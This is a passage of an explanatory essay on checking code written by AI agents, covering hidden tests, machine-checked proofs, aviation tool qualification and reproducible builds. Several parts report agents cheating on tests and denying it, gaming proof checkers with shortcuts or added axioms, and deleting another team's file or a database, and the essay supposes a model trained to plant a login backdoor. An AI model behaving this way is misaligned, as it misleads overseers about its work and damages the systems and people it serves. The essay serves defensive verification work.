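Asking an agent whether it cheated isn't a reliable check. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, and most of them would not admit to cheating when asked. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) instead plants shortcuts in coding tasks, and using one leaves a trace that software can detect and record automatically. This resembles mutation testing, except that the researchers plant opportunities to cheat instead of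 faults.

### Tests the agent cannot see

The simplest protection is to hide some of the tests from the agent. The agent can run the visible tests any number of times, and a separate system runs the hidden ones on the finished program. The function that gives free shipping only on orders of exactly 150 euros would fail a hidden test with an order of 120 euros. A team can also compare the two pass rates. If an agent's programs pass 98% of the visible tests and 80% of similar hidden ones, the agent has been fitting its code to the visible tests.

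Hidden tests become weaker evidence of correctness as they are reused. If the agent learns the result of each attempt and can try again, a faulty program eventually passes. Tests that become public may also enter the training data of later models. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) gave this kind of contamination as a reason to abandon the benchmark, even though its tests are hidden from the agent during each run.

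Hiding a test from the agent doesn't help if the test's author misread the request in the same way. Somebody else should therefore write at least some of the tests, working from the request and not from the code. The shop owner could do this with two examples, a 99.99-euro order that is charged for shipping and a 100-euro order that ships free. Another company's model could draft more cases, though it may make some of the same mistakes as the agent.

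A reported pass is also no evidence of correctness if the tests ran on the wrong version or didn't run at all. Jarmak treats this as a separate problem from weak tests and recommends tying each result to the exact versions of the program, tests and environment used. A team can do that by having its own system, which the agent can't access, fetch the saved code and a clean copy of the tests.

Some cheating leaves the finished program looking fine. In Gray Swan's scenario, the agent freed up space by deleting another team's file, so a test that measured free space would have passed. The evidence of cheating was in the commands the agent had run. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, urges evaluators to search the transcripts of agents' runs for cheating, and a team that gives agents access to shared systems has the same reason to read them.

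## What machine-checked proof adds

Tests show what a program does on the inputs somebody tried. A mathematical proof can cover every input, and if its author writes out every step, a computer can check it. Engineers have used such proofs for decades, but mostly on small programs whose failure would have severe consequences, because the proofs took so long to write. Language models can now write many of these proofs.

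### A strict checker and a random author

A proof checker is a program that takes a statement, such as "this function never returns a negative number", and a proposed proof of it. It accepts the proof only if each step follows from earlier ones by fixed logical rules. Lean and Coq, two widely used proof checkers, are also programming languages, so people can write a program and prove statements about it in the same system.

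Checking a proof takes no ingenuity, even if finding it took months of guesswork. Lean leaves the final check to a small core program. As long as that core works, a false statement won't get through, even if the surrounding software has bugs or the proof's author is careless. The check is also deterministic, so anyone can repeat it and get the same result.

An agent's randomness then does much less harm. The imaginary agent described earlier can never solve two of its ten tasks, and when it retried until its programs passed the tests, 22% of the accepted programs were faulty. If it also had to prove each program correct, it would never get one accepted for the two impossible tasks. For each of the other eight, it might need a thousand attempts at a proof, but the 999 failures would use up only time and computing power.

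A proof covers only the finished program, though. An agent with access to a live database could still delete it while looking for a proof.

### Two sorting programs

Suppose a team wants a sorting function and writes the specification "the output is in order, smallest first". An agent delivers this:

```
def sort_a(items):
    return []
```

If a sorting program's specification requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list meets it, because an empty list has no item that comes before a smaller one. The checker accepts the proof even though the program is useless.

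The team adds "and contains the same items" to the specification. For the input `[3]`, `sort_a` returns a list without the 3, so no proof exists that it meets the new specification, and the checker will reject every attempt. A rejection alone doesn't show that the program is wrong, because the checker also rejects flawed proofs about correct programs. But somebody could prove that `sort_a` breaks the specification, using `[3]` as the counterexample.

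The agent's next program takes the items one at a time and puts each in its place:

```
def sort_b(items):
    result = []
    for x in items:
        i = 0
        while i < len(result) and result[i] < x:
            i = i + 1
        result.insert(i, x)
    return result
```

The proof relies on an invariant, a statement that is true before every round of the outer loop. Here the invariant is that `result` is in order and contains exactly the items handled so far. It is true at the start because `result` is empty and no items have been handled. In each round, the inner loop moves past the items smaller than x, so every item from position i onwards is at least as large as x. Inserting x at that position keeps the list in order and adds one item. When the outer loop ends, the program has handled every item, so `result` is the sorted list.

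| | "In order" | "In order, with the same items" |
|---|---|---|
| **`sort_a`, which returns an empty list** | Checker accepts a proof | No proof exists |
| **`sort_b`, which inserts each item** | Checker accepts a proof | Checker accepts a proof |

This argument works for lists of any length, whereas the model checker in the C++ comparison followed each loop for only ten rounds.

"The same items" is still ambiguous. If it means only that every item in one list also appears in the other, a program that turns `[2, 2, 1]` into `[1, 2]` meets the specification. The formal version should require each item to appear equally often in both lists.

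### Proving a compiler or checking what it produces

One approach is to prove a tool correct once and then trust all its output. The best-known example is CompCert, a C compiler by Xavier Leroy and colleagues at the French research institute Inria. They used Coq to prove that the compiled program does nothing the source program doesn't permit, which is essentially Marcozzi and colleagues' definition of correct compilation. The proof covers most of the compiler's work. Yang and colleagues spent about six years of processor time testing CompCert and found no errors in the proved parts.

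The alternative is to check each result. Amir Pnueli, Michael Siegel and Eli Singerman proposed this for compilers in 1998 and called it translation validation. After each compilation, a separate tool tries to prove that the compiled program behaves as its source requires. The compiler doesn't have to be free of bugs, because the tool will reject a wrong translation.

In 1997, George Necula published a similar idea, called proof-carrying code, for programs from untrusted sources. The supplier attaches a proof that the program obeys a safety rule, for example that it never reads memory outside its own area, and the recipient's computer checks the proof before running the program. If somebody alters the program on the way, either the proof no longer fits and the computer rejects the program, or the altered program still obeys the rule.

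Checking each result suits agents much better than proving the agent itself correct. Proving a language model correct would require prompts with an exact meaning, which English prompts lack, and the proof would have to be redone for the next model. But an agent can deliver a proof with each program, as suppliers do in Necula's scheme. Trail of Bits calls for similar tools to prove that a model's changes preserve a program's intended behaviour.

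CompCert combines the two methods. An unproved part of the compiler assigns values to registers, and a proved checker examines each assignment. A developer could therefore use the random register choices that Van Doren imagined without weakening CompCert's guarantee.

An existing program can also serve as the specification for its replacement. In *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (2026), agents improved the performance of Lean functions and whole applications, with machine-checked proofs that the changes were correct.

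### How well models write verified programs

*A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) collects 12,504 formal specifications in three languages. Nine models attempted more than 2,000 tasks in each language. For each task, a model received a specification and had to write both a program and a proof that the program met it. If the checker rejected the result, the model received the error messages and tried again, usually up to five attempts in all. Ordinary software also checked for known ways of cheating, such as the Lean command `sorry`, which makes the checker accept a statement without a proof.

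| Language | Best single model | At least one of nine models |
|---|---|---|
| **Dafny** | 68% | 82% |
| **Verus, for Rust programs** | 31% | 44% |
| **Lean** | 18% | 27% |

Dafny and Verus find much of each proof automatically, but the software that does this is far larger than Lean's core, so users must trust more code. Verus is harder than Dafny partly because its proofs must deal with machine-level details such as overflow, which the models ignored when translating Trail of Bits's C function. Bursuc and colleagues suspect that models did worst in Lean because their training focused on mathematical proofs.

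These tasks typically needed fewer than 100 lines of code. In *Vero*, Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026) translated 43 whole projects into Lean from other languages and tested agents on them. The projects had 2,705 specifications in total, and the agents had 90 minutes for each project. The best agent, GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting, proved 87% of the specifications but completed only 27 projects (63%). Claude Opus 4.8 completed eight and was often still writing proofs when time ran out.

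The specifications that GPT-5.5 couldn't prove tended to depend on shared facts about the whole project, which the agent had to discover and prove first. Some of its failures were attempts to cheat, and the grading system rejected 14% of the remaining specifications for that reason.

Ye and colleagues published these results in August, and OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (October 2026) reports that several established benchmarks for formal reasoning are close to saturation, so researchers need harder tasks.

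Agents are better at proofs when people have already divided the work into small statements. In *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026), an agent running Claude Opus 4.7 proved all 4,257 statements in the core of Iris, a Coq system for reasoning about concurrent programs. It also proved the 217 statements that verify several components of Rust's standard library. No Coq expert helped the agent, but experts had already designed the statements and proved them.

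### What it cost to verify seL4

The operating-system kernel seL4 illustrates how much effort machine-checked proof used to take. An Australian team led by Gerwin Klein published the kernel's proof in 2009. The kernel had about 8,700 lines of C and the proof about 200,000 lines, or 23 per line of code. Designing and writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years. The proof took about 20, including nine spent on tools and methods that later projects could reuse.

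Proofs by agents are long too. In Vero, GPT-5.5 wrote a median of 65 lines of program and 1,077 lines of proof per project. But nobody has to read the proof to trust the result, and the agent took at most an hour and a half to write it. Vero's projects are mostly much smaller than seL4, and some of the hardest were not solved by any agent, so the comparison doesn't show that an agent could have verified seL4 with little effort. It does suggest that the labour of writing proofs will matter less and less in deciding whether to verify a program.

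### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

AI has also used machine-checked proof to settle a famous question about algorithms. The 3-SAT problem is to decide whether n yes-or-no variables can be set to satisfy every condition in a list, where each condition involves three of the variables. Trying all the choices takes about 2^n steps. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999, held that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps, for some fixed c greater than 0.

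In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains that the new algorithm's exponent grows in proportion to n log log n / √(log n), which eventually falls below any fixed fraction of n. The accompanying Lean proof gives a slightly weaker bound. Anthropic published its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), found by an internal Claude model and also accompanied by a Lean proof.

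Anyone who only wants to know whether the hypothesis is false can run the checker and read the theorem and its definitions, without following the argument. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Stefan Szeider, a computer scientist at TU Wien, found that the Lean theorem for OpenAI's result correctly states the intended result, though with a weaker bound that still refutes the hypothesis.

Checking a proof in Lean does not show that it follows the same argument as the printed paper. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) quotes Anthropic's paper as saying that AI models, not a mechanical check, compared the two. A mismatch could mean a mistake in the printed argument, but the Lean theorem would still be true.

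Szeider also calculated that on any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and conditions, OpenAI's algorithm tries every possibility. No computer could hold an input that large. The theorem is about how the running time grows as n increases without limit, so it doesn't guarantee a faster program for any input people will ever have.

A checked proof can also be hard to understand. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, OpenAI calls its manuscripts "a form of raw research data" and describes asking outside experts to organise groups to study them. Two researchers posted simpler proofs within days. A software team might also struggle to understand a proved program. It could still use the program but would find it hard to change.

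### When the specification is wrong

A proof shows only that the program meets the specification. Bursuc and colleagues examined a small random sample of the models' successful solutions by hand. About 9% of the specifications were too weak, and another 15% were poor translations, many of them by language models. So roughly a quarter of the accepted proofs in the sample were for specifications that didn't capture the intended task. Some of these programs may still have done what people wanted, but their proofs didn't guarantee it.

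People miss such errors too. In Vero, researchers reviewed every specification, but they also let agents submit proofs that a specification was impossible to meet, that several contradicted each other, or that the reference program was wrong. These proofs exposed several errors the reviewers had missed. They can't reveal a specification that is merely too weak, such as "the output is in order", because programs can meet it.

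An agent can also write the same misreading into both the program and the specification, just as it can into a program and its tests. The proof will then be valid even if the program wrongly charges shipping to a customer who spends exactly 100 euros, so someone who knows what the shop owner wants needs to read the specification.

### Properties that nobody wrote down

A specification can be correct and still leave out something important. Suppose a function must return true exactly when a user has typed the right password. A program that compares the typed text with the password one character at a time, and stops at the first difference, meets that specification. But it takes slightly longer when more of the leading characters are right, so an attacker who can measure the difference can work out the password one character at a time. For a password of eight lower-case letters, that takes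 at most 208 guesses instead of about 209 billion.

This is a side channel, a way for information to leak other than through the program's output. Trail of Bits notes that most programming languages give programmers no way to require that code take the same time on every input. It has extended LLVM so that the compiler can preserve this property.

A specification of what a function returns may also leave out what the function does while it runs. In *Contract Based Verification of Non-functional Requirements for Embedded Automotive C Code*, Amilon, Sevenhuijsen and colleagues (2026) studied control software from Scania trucks. They point out that a C function can provably meet its specification and still make a forbidden call to a function in another part of the system. Language models had broken rules of this kind when writing such code. The researchers built a tool that checks which outside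 functions a piece of code may call and in what order. In a preliminary experiment, two models wrote code that passed all the checks.

Speed is also easy to leave out of a specification. In five of Vero's runs, an agent replaced a complicated algorithm with a simpler, less efficient one and proved all the specifications. The substitution was legitimate because nobody had specified the running time. Proving claims about running time can be laborious. Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026) describes an obvious fact about the speed of a few simple operations that is very complicated to formalise, though OpenAI has since posted a Lean proof of a much harder result in the same area.

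Other requirements may have no useful formal version. Nobody has a formula for whether customers will understand a checkout page, so the shop owner still has to watch some of them use it.

### The compiler, the hardware and the checker

Every proof about a program also rests on assumptions about the software and hardware the program depends on. The original seL4 proof covered the C code and assumed that the compiler, the hardware and about 600 lines of assembly code worked correctly. In 2013, Klein and two colleagues used translation validation to extend the proof to the machine code GCC produced, so it no longer depended on the compiler. The experiments by Tan and colleagues suggest that assuming the compiler is correct adds little risk for ordinary programs.

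Hardware is harder for proofs to cover. The Spectre attacks, published in 2018, read secret data by exploiting the way processors guess which instructions will come next. Proofs about software normally use a simplified description of the processor that leaves out this guessing.

A proof may also assume that a library behaves as its documentation says. A false assumption can make a false conclusion provable, so an agent could cheat by adding one. Lean can list the basic assumptions, or axioms, that a proof depends on, and Vero's grading system rejected proofs that used any axiom outside an approved list.

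The checker could also have bugs. Computer scientist Bill Gasarch writes in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that Lean has a good track record, but he expects people to find and fix some bugs in it. He worries more that somebody will translate a theorem into Lean incorrectly. I think checker bugs matter more with agents than with human authors, because an agent may make thousands of attempts and needs only one to be accepted. Running the proof through a second, independently written checker would make it much harder for a bug in one of them to let a false proof through.

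### Testing the specification

Defenders of formal proof reply that a specification is usually shorter than the code, as the one for sorting is, so people can examine it more carefully. It isn't always much shorter. The most abstract specification of seL4 had about 4,900 lines, more than half as many as the C code, and a specification for the shipping function would be about as long as the function. But a team can keep a specification it has already reviewed even if an agent rewrites the code every week, though the agent has to produce a new proof each time.

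People can also test a specification. In *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases*, Cunha and Macedo (2025) had GPT-5 write small examples that a specification should allow or forbid. The examples detected many of the wrong specifications that students had written in formal methods courses.

One requirement was "only students can be enrolled in courses". The students had written 161 different incorrect specifications of it. The most common one forbade professors from being enrolled, which is a different rule because a person can be both a professor and a student. GPT-5 wrote one example with an enrolled student, which a correct specification should allow, and another with an enrolled professor who was not a student, which it should forbid. The incorrect specification also allowed the first and forbade the second. An example with an enrolled person who was both would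 have exposed the error.

A team can also try its specification on programs it knows are wrong, much as mutation testing tries tests on faulty code. For sorting, it might use a program that returns an empty list, one that sorts but drops duplicates, and one that returns its input unchanged. The specification "the output is in order" rules out only the last, so the team would learn that it was too weak before asking an agent to write any code.

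## Where a repeatable tool is still needed

Tests and proofs let a team judge a program without trusting whoever or whatever wrote it. But checking everything takes a lot of work, and engineers would sometimes rather check a tool thoroughly and then use its output without reading it. Aviation has a written rule on when they may do that.

### When engineers must qualify a tool

Most makers of aircraft software follow the standard DO-178C. It isn't compulsory, but the US aviation regulator, the FAA, accepts it as a way to get software approved (circular *AC 20-115D*). A companion standard, DO-330, covers tool qualification, the formal evidence that engineers may rely on a tool without checking its output.

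Under DO-178C, engineers must qualify a tool if it replaces, reduces or automates a required step and nobody verifies its output. They can leave the tool unqualified if they verify the output independently of it. The Forum for Aeronautical Software's *FTP1055 Tool Qualification Impacts* (2020), an explanatory paper from a user group, gives the example of compilers, which aviation projects typically don't qualify because they test the compiled program anyway.

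The amount of evidence depends on how much harm an error could do. DO-178C gives software a level from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to D, where the effects would be minor. It also sorts tools by three criteria, which Pothon (2015) explains in *Dissimilar tools*. The software level and the tool's criterion together determine the tool qualification level (TQL), from TQL-1, the most demanding, to TQL-5. The levels below come from Rapita Systems, which sells testing tools, and from Pothon (2013), *DO-330/ED-215 Benefits of the New Tool Qualification Document*.

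| Criterion | Example | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1. The output becomes part of the aircraft's software, so the tool could insert an error** | A generator turns diagrams into C code that nobody reviews | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| **2. The tool could miss an error, and engineers use its result to skip some other step** | An analyser shows that the code never divides by zero, so engineers drop other tests for that fault | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
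| **3. The tool could miss an error, but replaces only the check it performs** | A checker confirms that the code follows the project's coding rules | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

TQL-1 has 76 objectives, many of them about how the tool's makers developed it. TQL-5 has 14 and treats the tool as a black box.

Checking a generator's output can be cheaper than qualifying the generator, and some companies told researchers working for the FAA that they saw little reason to qualify one. But Pothon explains that a team with a qualified generator may be able to reduce its testing of the generated code, while a team with an unqualified one has to do all of that testing itself.

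### Whether a qualified tool has to be deterministic

DO-178B, the previous version of the standard, allowed engineers to qualify only deterministic tools. The FAA research found that companies didn't know how to show that a tool was deterministic. The agency had already told its staff to accept a looser reading, in which a tool counted as deterministic if engineers could show that every possible variation in its output was correct. One example was a diagram editor that saved its data in an order the user couldn't control, so two saved files might differ even though both described the same diagram.

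Even under the looser reading, tools that affect the final executable file had to produce exactly the same output every time. Engineers could not have qualified Van Doren's imaginary compiler, which picks registers at random, even though it always translates correctly. One practical reason is that engineers test a particular file. If a rebuild produced a different file, they would have to show that their test results still applied.

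Language models don't meet even the looser definition, because nobody can show that every program a model might write for a request is correct. Removing the randomness would not make them fit the aviation rules either. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) notes that DO-178C relies on engineers tracing source code back through a design to written requirements. A model's behaviour comes from its training and its weights, which no requirements document specifies.

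### What aviation regulators say about AI tools

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) applies the same principle to AI. In a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities in September 2026, EASA (2026) writes that AI tools may not need qualification if their outputs are "fully and independently verified". According to EASA, an organisation that relies on an output in safety-related work without such verification should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. The paper describes EASA's approach and isn't a regulation.

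Olivier Charrier (2026), who works for the software company Wind River, is more pessimistic in *AI-Based Tooling*. He presented these slides in June at a workshop of ELISA, a project on using Linux in safety-critical systems. He writes that AI results are probabilistic approximations, which don't really fit a qualification process built on determinism and predictability. He concludes that "until the qualification standard is updated, we need a human in the loop."

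EASA and Charrier can both be right, because EASA's exemption is for tools whose output somebody verifies, while Charrier asks whether an AI tool can earn certification credit without human involvement. Suppose an agent writes a flight-control function. If engineers review and test it as thoroughly as DO-178C requires, they don't need the agent to be reliable, and its randomness doesn't matter. To skip the review because the agent is usually right, they would have to qualify the agent, and the current standards give them no obvious way to do that.

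According to Pothon, a qualified tool can verify the output of an unqualified one, so people don't have to do all of the checking. This has worked for simple output such as configuration tables, but complex source code still needs some manual review. Reviewers need enough time and knowledge to find mistakes, and EASA warns that simply putting a human "in the loop" is not enough.

The check must be independent of the code as well. Charrier suggests using AI to write requirements for existing code. If an agent did this for a function with a bug, it might describe the bug as intended behaviour, and the function would then pass a check against requirements derived from its own code. Somebody would have to compare the requirements with what the aircraft needs.

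New standards may change which tools engineers can qualify. ELISA's *AI-based Tooling* lists ISO 22440, a draft international standard with an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools, and ED-324, an aviation standard for AI planned for publication at the end of 2026.

### Starting again after each update

Even if engineers found a way to qualify a language model, they would face the problem again with the next version. Under DO-178C, engineers who change a code generator or its settings should analyse how the change affects the code, as the FAA notes in its comparison of DO-178B and DO-178C. With a rule-based generator, they can look up which rules changed and concentrate on the code those rules affect. A new language model may differ from the old one in billions of weights, and nobody can tell from the weights which programs it will write differently.

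After a model is updated, the cautious response is to repeat the whole evaluation, counting runs from zero. By the earlier arithmetic, a tester needs about 30,000 checked runs without a failure to be 95% confident that a model fails less than once in 10,000 uses.

Software can do part of this work. *ReCatcher* (2025) describes a system that compares Python code written by different versions of a model and looks for regressions, or ways in which the new version does worse. The researchers tested it on nine model versions and found that merging two models could reduce or worsen regressions, depending on what the models specialised in. They recommend testing for common regressions before adopting a new model. This is sensible for any team, but it provides far less evidence than qualification would require.

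A company could instead keep a fixed copy of an open model for the length of a project. It would miss improvements in later versions and would still have to qualify the copy it kept.

### Matching a program to its source

Repeatability also helps people outside the team. Most users run programs that somebody else compiled, so clean source code protects them only if the program was compiled from it. In the SolarWinds attack, discovered in 2020, intruders altered a network-management program while the company's system was building it. Thousands of customers installed the altered program, although the company's stored source code did not contain the malicious addition.

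A reproducible build guards against this. Anyone who compiles the same source in the same way gets a bit-for-bit identical file. If several independent people compile the published source and none of them gets the published program, they know something is wrong. Reproducible builds require a deterministic compiler, and developers also have to remove incidental differences, such as the date that some tools write into each file.

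In 1984, Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, described an attack that is much harder to detect. Thompson changed a C compiler so that whenever it compiled the Unix login program, it added a secret password. A second change made the compiler add both changes whenever it compiled a new copy of itself. Thompson could then delete them from the compiler's source code. Anyone who compiled the clean source with the infected compiler would get another infected compiler, and reading the source would not reveal the attack.

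An ordinary reproducible build would not expose this if everybody started with the infected compiler, because they would all get the same infected file. David A. Wheeler proposed a stronger check, called diverse double-compiling. It works like this:

1. Compile the suspect compiler's source with a second, unrelated compiler. The result has different machine code from the suspect compiler, but it should do the same job.
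2. Use that result to compile the same source again.
3. Compare the new file with the suspect compiler. If the suspect compiler is clean and was built from this source in the same way, the two files should be identical. If it is infected, they will differ.

The check assumes that the second compiler doesn't carry the same infection. It also needs a deterministic compiler, because with Van Doren's random compiler the files would differ even if nobody had tampered with anything.

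An agent causes no difficulty here if the team saves and publishes the code it writes, because the build starts from that code. It does cause difficulty if the team treats the prompts as the source. In *Preferred form of modification*, on the Linux news site LWN, excors (2026) compared repeating a model's output from a fixed seed to any other reproducible build, since both need much the same software and hardware. But excors pointed out that an agent's work also depends on web searches, files and the user's replies. Outsiders would need all of these to repeat the run.

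If nobody reads the generated code, the model is also in a similar position to Thompson's compiler. If somebody had trained it to add a secret password to login pages, the prompts would look as innocent as Thompson's source code, and users would have no saved code to inspect.

### Finding out what an agent did

Engineers investigating an accident also benefit from being able to repeat it. If PocketOS gave the same agent the same task again in a safe copy of its system, the agent might not delete anything.

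A complete log can partly make up for being unable to repeat an agent's run. If the harness records every reply from the model and the output of every command, engineers can go through the run step by step without calling the model again. The log shows what the agent did, but not whether a new instruction would have prevented a mistake. Testing that takes many fresh runs, which may be impossible if the provider has withdrawn the model. This is a particular problem for products such as aircraft, which stay in service for decades.

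### Regenerating code from prompts

If a team keeps only its prompts and has an agent regenerate the program, the tests that an earlier version passed show that the agent can write a correct program, but the new version could still be wrong.

Suppose an agent gets a certain program right 99 times in 100, with independent errors. A team that generates the program once and saves it has a 1% chance of saving a faulty one. A team that regenerates it on each of 250 working days has a 92% chance of at least one faulty build during the year. Tests that catch 90% of the faulty versions would reduce that chance to about 22%, but the team would have to run them on every build.

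Regenerating a program can cause trouble even when every version is correct. Suppose the shop's order program saves dates in a file, and the specification doesn't mention the format. Monday's version writes 3 April as 03/04. Tuesday's version puts the month first, so it reads the same entry as 4 March. Each version works with its own files. The team could add the date format to the specification, but it would also have to think of every other choice that must stay the same, whereas saving the code preserves them all.

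Some products use a model to write code while the user waits, for example to turn a question into a database query. If a shop owner asks each month for the previous month's sales, the model may write a query that counts cancelled orders one time and a query that leaves them out the next. Both are reasonable readings of the question, but the owner might see a fall in sales that never happened. For a figure that people compare over time, somebody should check a query once and save it for reuse. Nobody can check in advance the query for a one-off question, so a safer design lets the model read the database but not change it, and shows the user what the query counted.

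### Letting an agent write the generator

Teams can combine the two approaches by having a coding agent write a deterministic tool. Suppose a company needs to make the same kind of change in 2,000 source files. If an agent edits each file separately and gets 99.5% of them right, about ten files will contain mistakes, and a reviewer would have to search all 2,000 to find them. If the agent instead writes a script to make the changes, engineers can review the script, test it on a varied sample of files, and then run it on the rest.

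A mistake in the script may affect hundreds of files, but it is also more likely to appear in the sample. Correcting the script and rerunning it on the original files repairs them all. *The New Compiler Stack* (2026), a survey of language models in compiler work, gives this as the main advantage of the design, since people can inspect, verify and reuse the script.

The compiler that Carlini's agents wrote shows that a tool needs more than fixed rules. Jones found that the compiler silently accepted programs with errors that the C standard requires a compiler to report. Users who compiled such a program again would probably still get no warning.

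Generators are easier to check if their output is simple. The FAA research lists conditions that had helped companies qualify such tools. The generated code was little more than a sequence of calls to a handwritten, fully verified library, and the generator had to produce no code if something went wrong. An agent's generator could follow the same rules, which would leave reviewers with less to examine.

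An agent can also produce the input to an existing generator. In the earlier speed controller example, it might add the box marked "gain 2" to the diagram. An engineer who understands the vehicle reviews the diagram, and the generator turns it into `y = 2.0 * u;`. On an aircraft project, the agent might then need no qualification, because somebody had fully verified its diagram. The generator would need qualification if nobody reviewed the C code. If the agent wrote "gain 3" and the engineer missed it, the generator would carry the error into the program.

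### A survey on vibe modeling

Chakraborty, Mittermaier and Michael (2026), in *The Case for Vibe Modeling*, propose a less formal version of this design. The user describes a system in conversation with a language model, which produces a diagram or similar summary that people can review before anyone generates code. The name comes from "vibe coding", developing software by chatting with a language model.

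The researchers surveyed 17 students at two universities about the idea, presenting four hypothetical ways of working. In one, the language model would write the code first and then reconstruct a diagram from it. All 12 students who answered the question about overreliance leaned towards concern. In another, the students would review the diagrams before a deterministic tool generated the code, and only 4 of 11 leaned towards concern about overreliance.

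Only seven students rated the usefulness of vibe modeling. Six of them gave it more than 60 on a scale from 1 to 101 for understanding generated code, and five gave it more than 50 for checking the code. The students judged written scenarios rather than a working tool, so the survey didn't measure whether vibe modeling reduces errors. The lower concern about overreliance could be a bad sign if it led people to check the diagrams less carefully. Seven students also cited the risk of misleading or invented information as a reason not to trust the diagram-first approach.

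The diagrams may also omit details that a deterministic tool needs. Chakraborty and colleagues include class diagrams and architecture sketches, which are meant to be lightweight. A class diagram of the shop might show that each order has a total and a shipping charge, but not whether a 100-euro order ships free. A generator could produce only an outline of the code from it, and a person or language model would have to write the rest.

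### What different situations require

In the table, "output checks" means tests, reviews or proofs of what a tool produces, and "repeatability" means the same input must give the same result.

| Situation | What it requires | Why |
|---|---|---|
| **An agent writes a program, and the team saves it** | Output checks | The code stays the same after the check. |
| **An agent writes aircraft software that engineers fully verify** | Output checks | Under EASA's principle, the agent may not need qualification. |
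| **A generator writes aircraft software that nobody reviews** | Both | Engineers must check the generator thoroughly in advance, and it must then keep following the rules they checked. |
| **Outsiders compare a published program with its source** | Repeatability | They need an identical file. A match doesn't show that the source is correct. |
| **A team regenerates its program from prompts at every build** | Both | Every new version needs checking, and it must still work with existing files and other programs. |
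| **A model writes a query for a one-off question** | Output checks | Nobody will run the query again, but a wrong answer could still mislead the user. |
| **A manager compares the same figure every month** | Both | The query must be right, and its definition must not change between months. |
| **An agent writes a script to change 2,000 files** | Both | Engineers check the script once and rely on it to apply the same rules to every file. |
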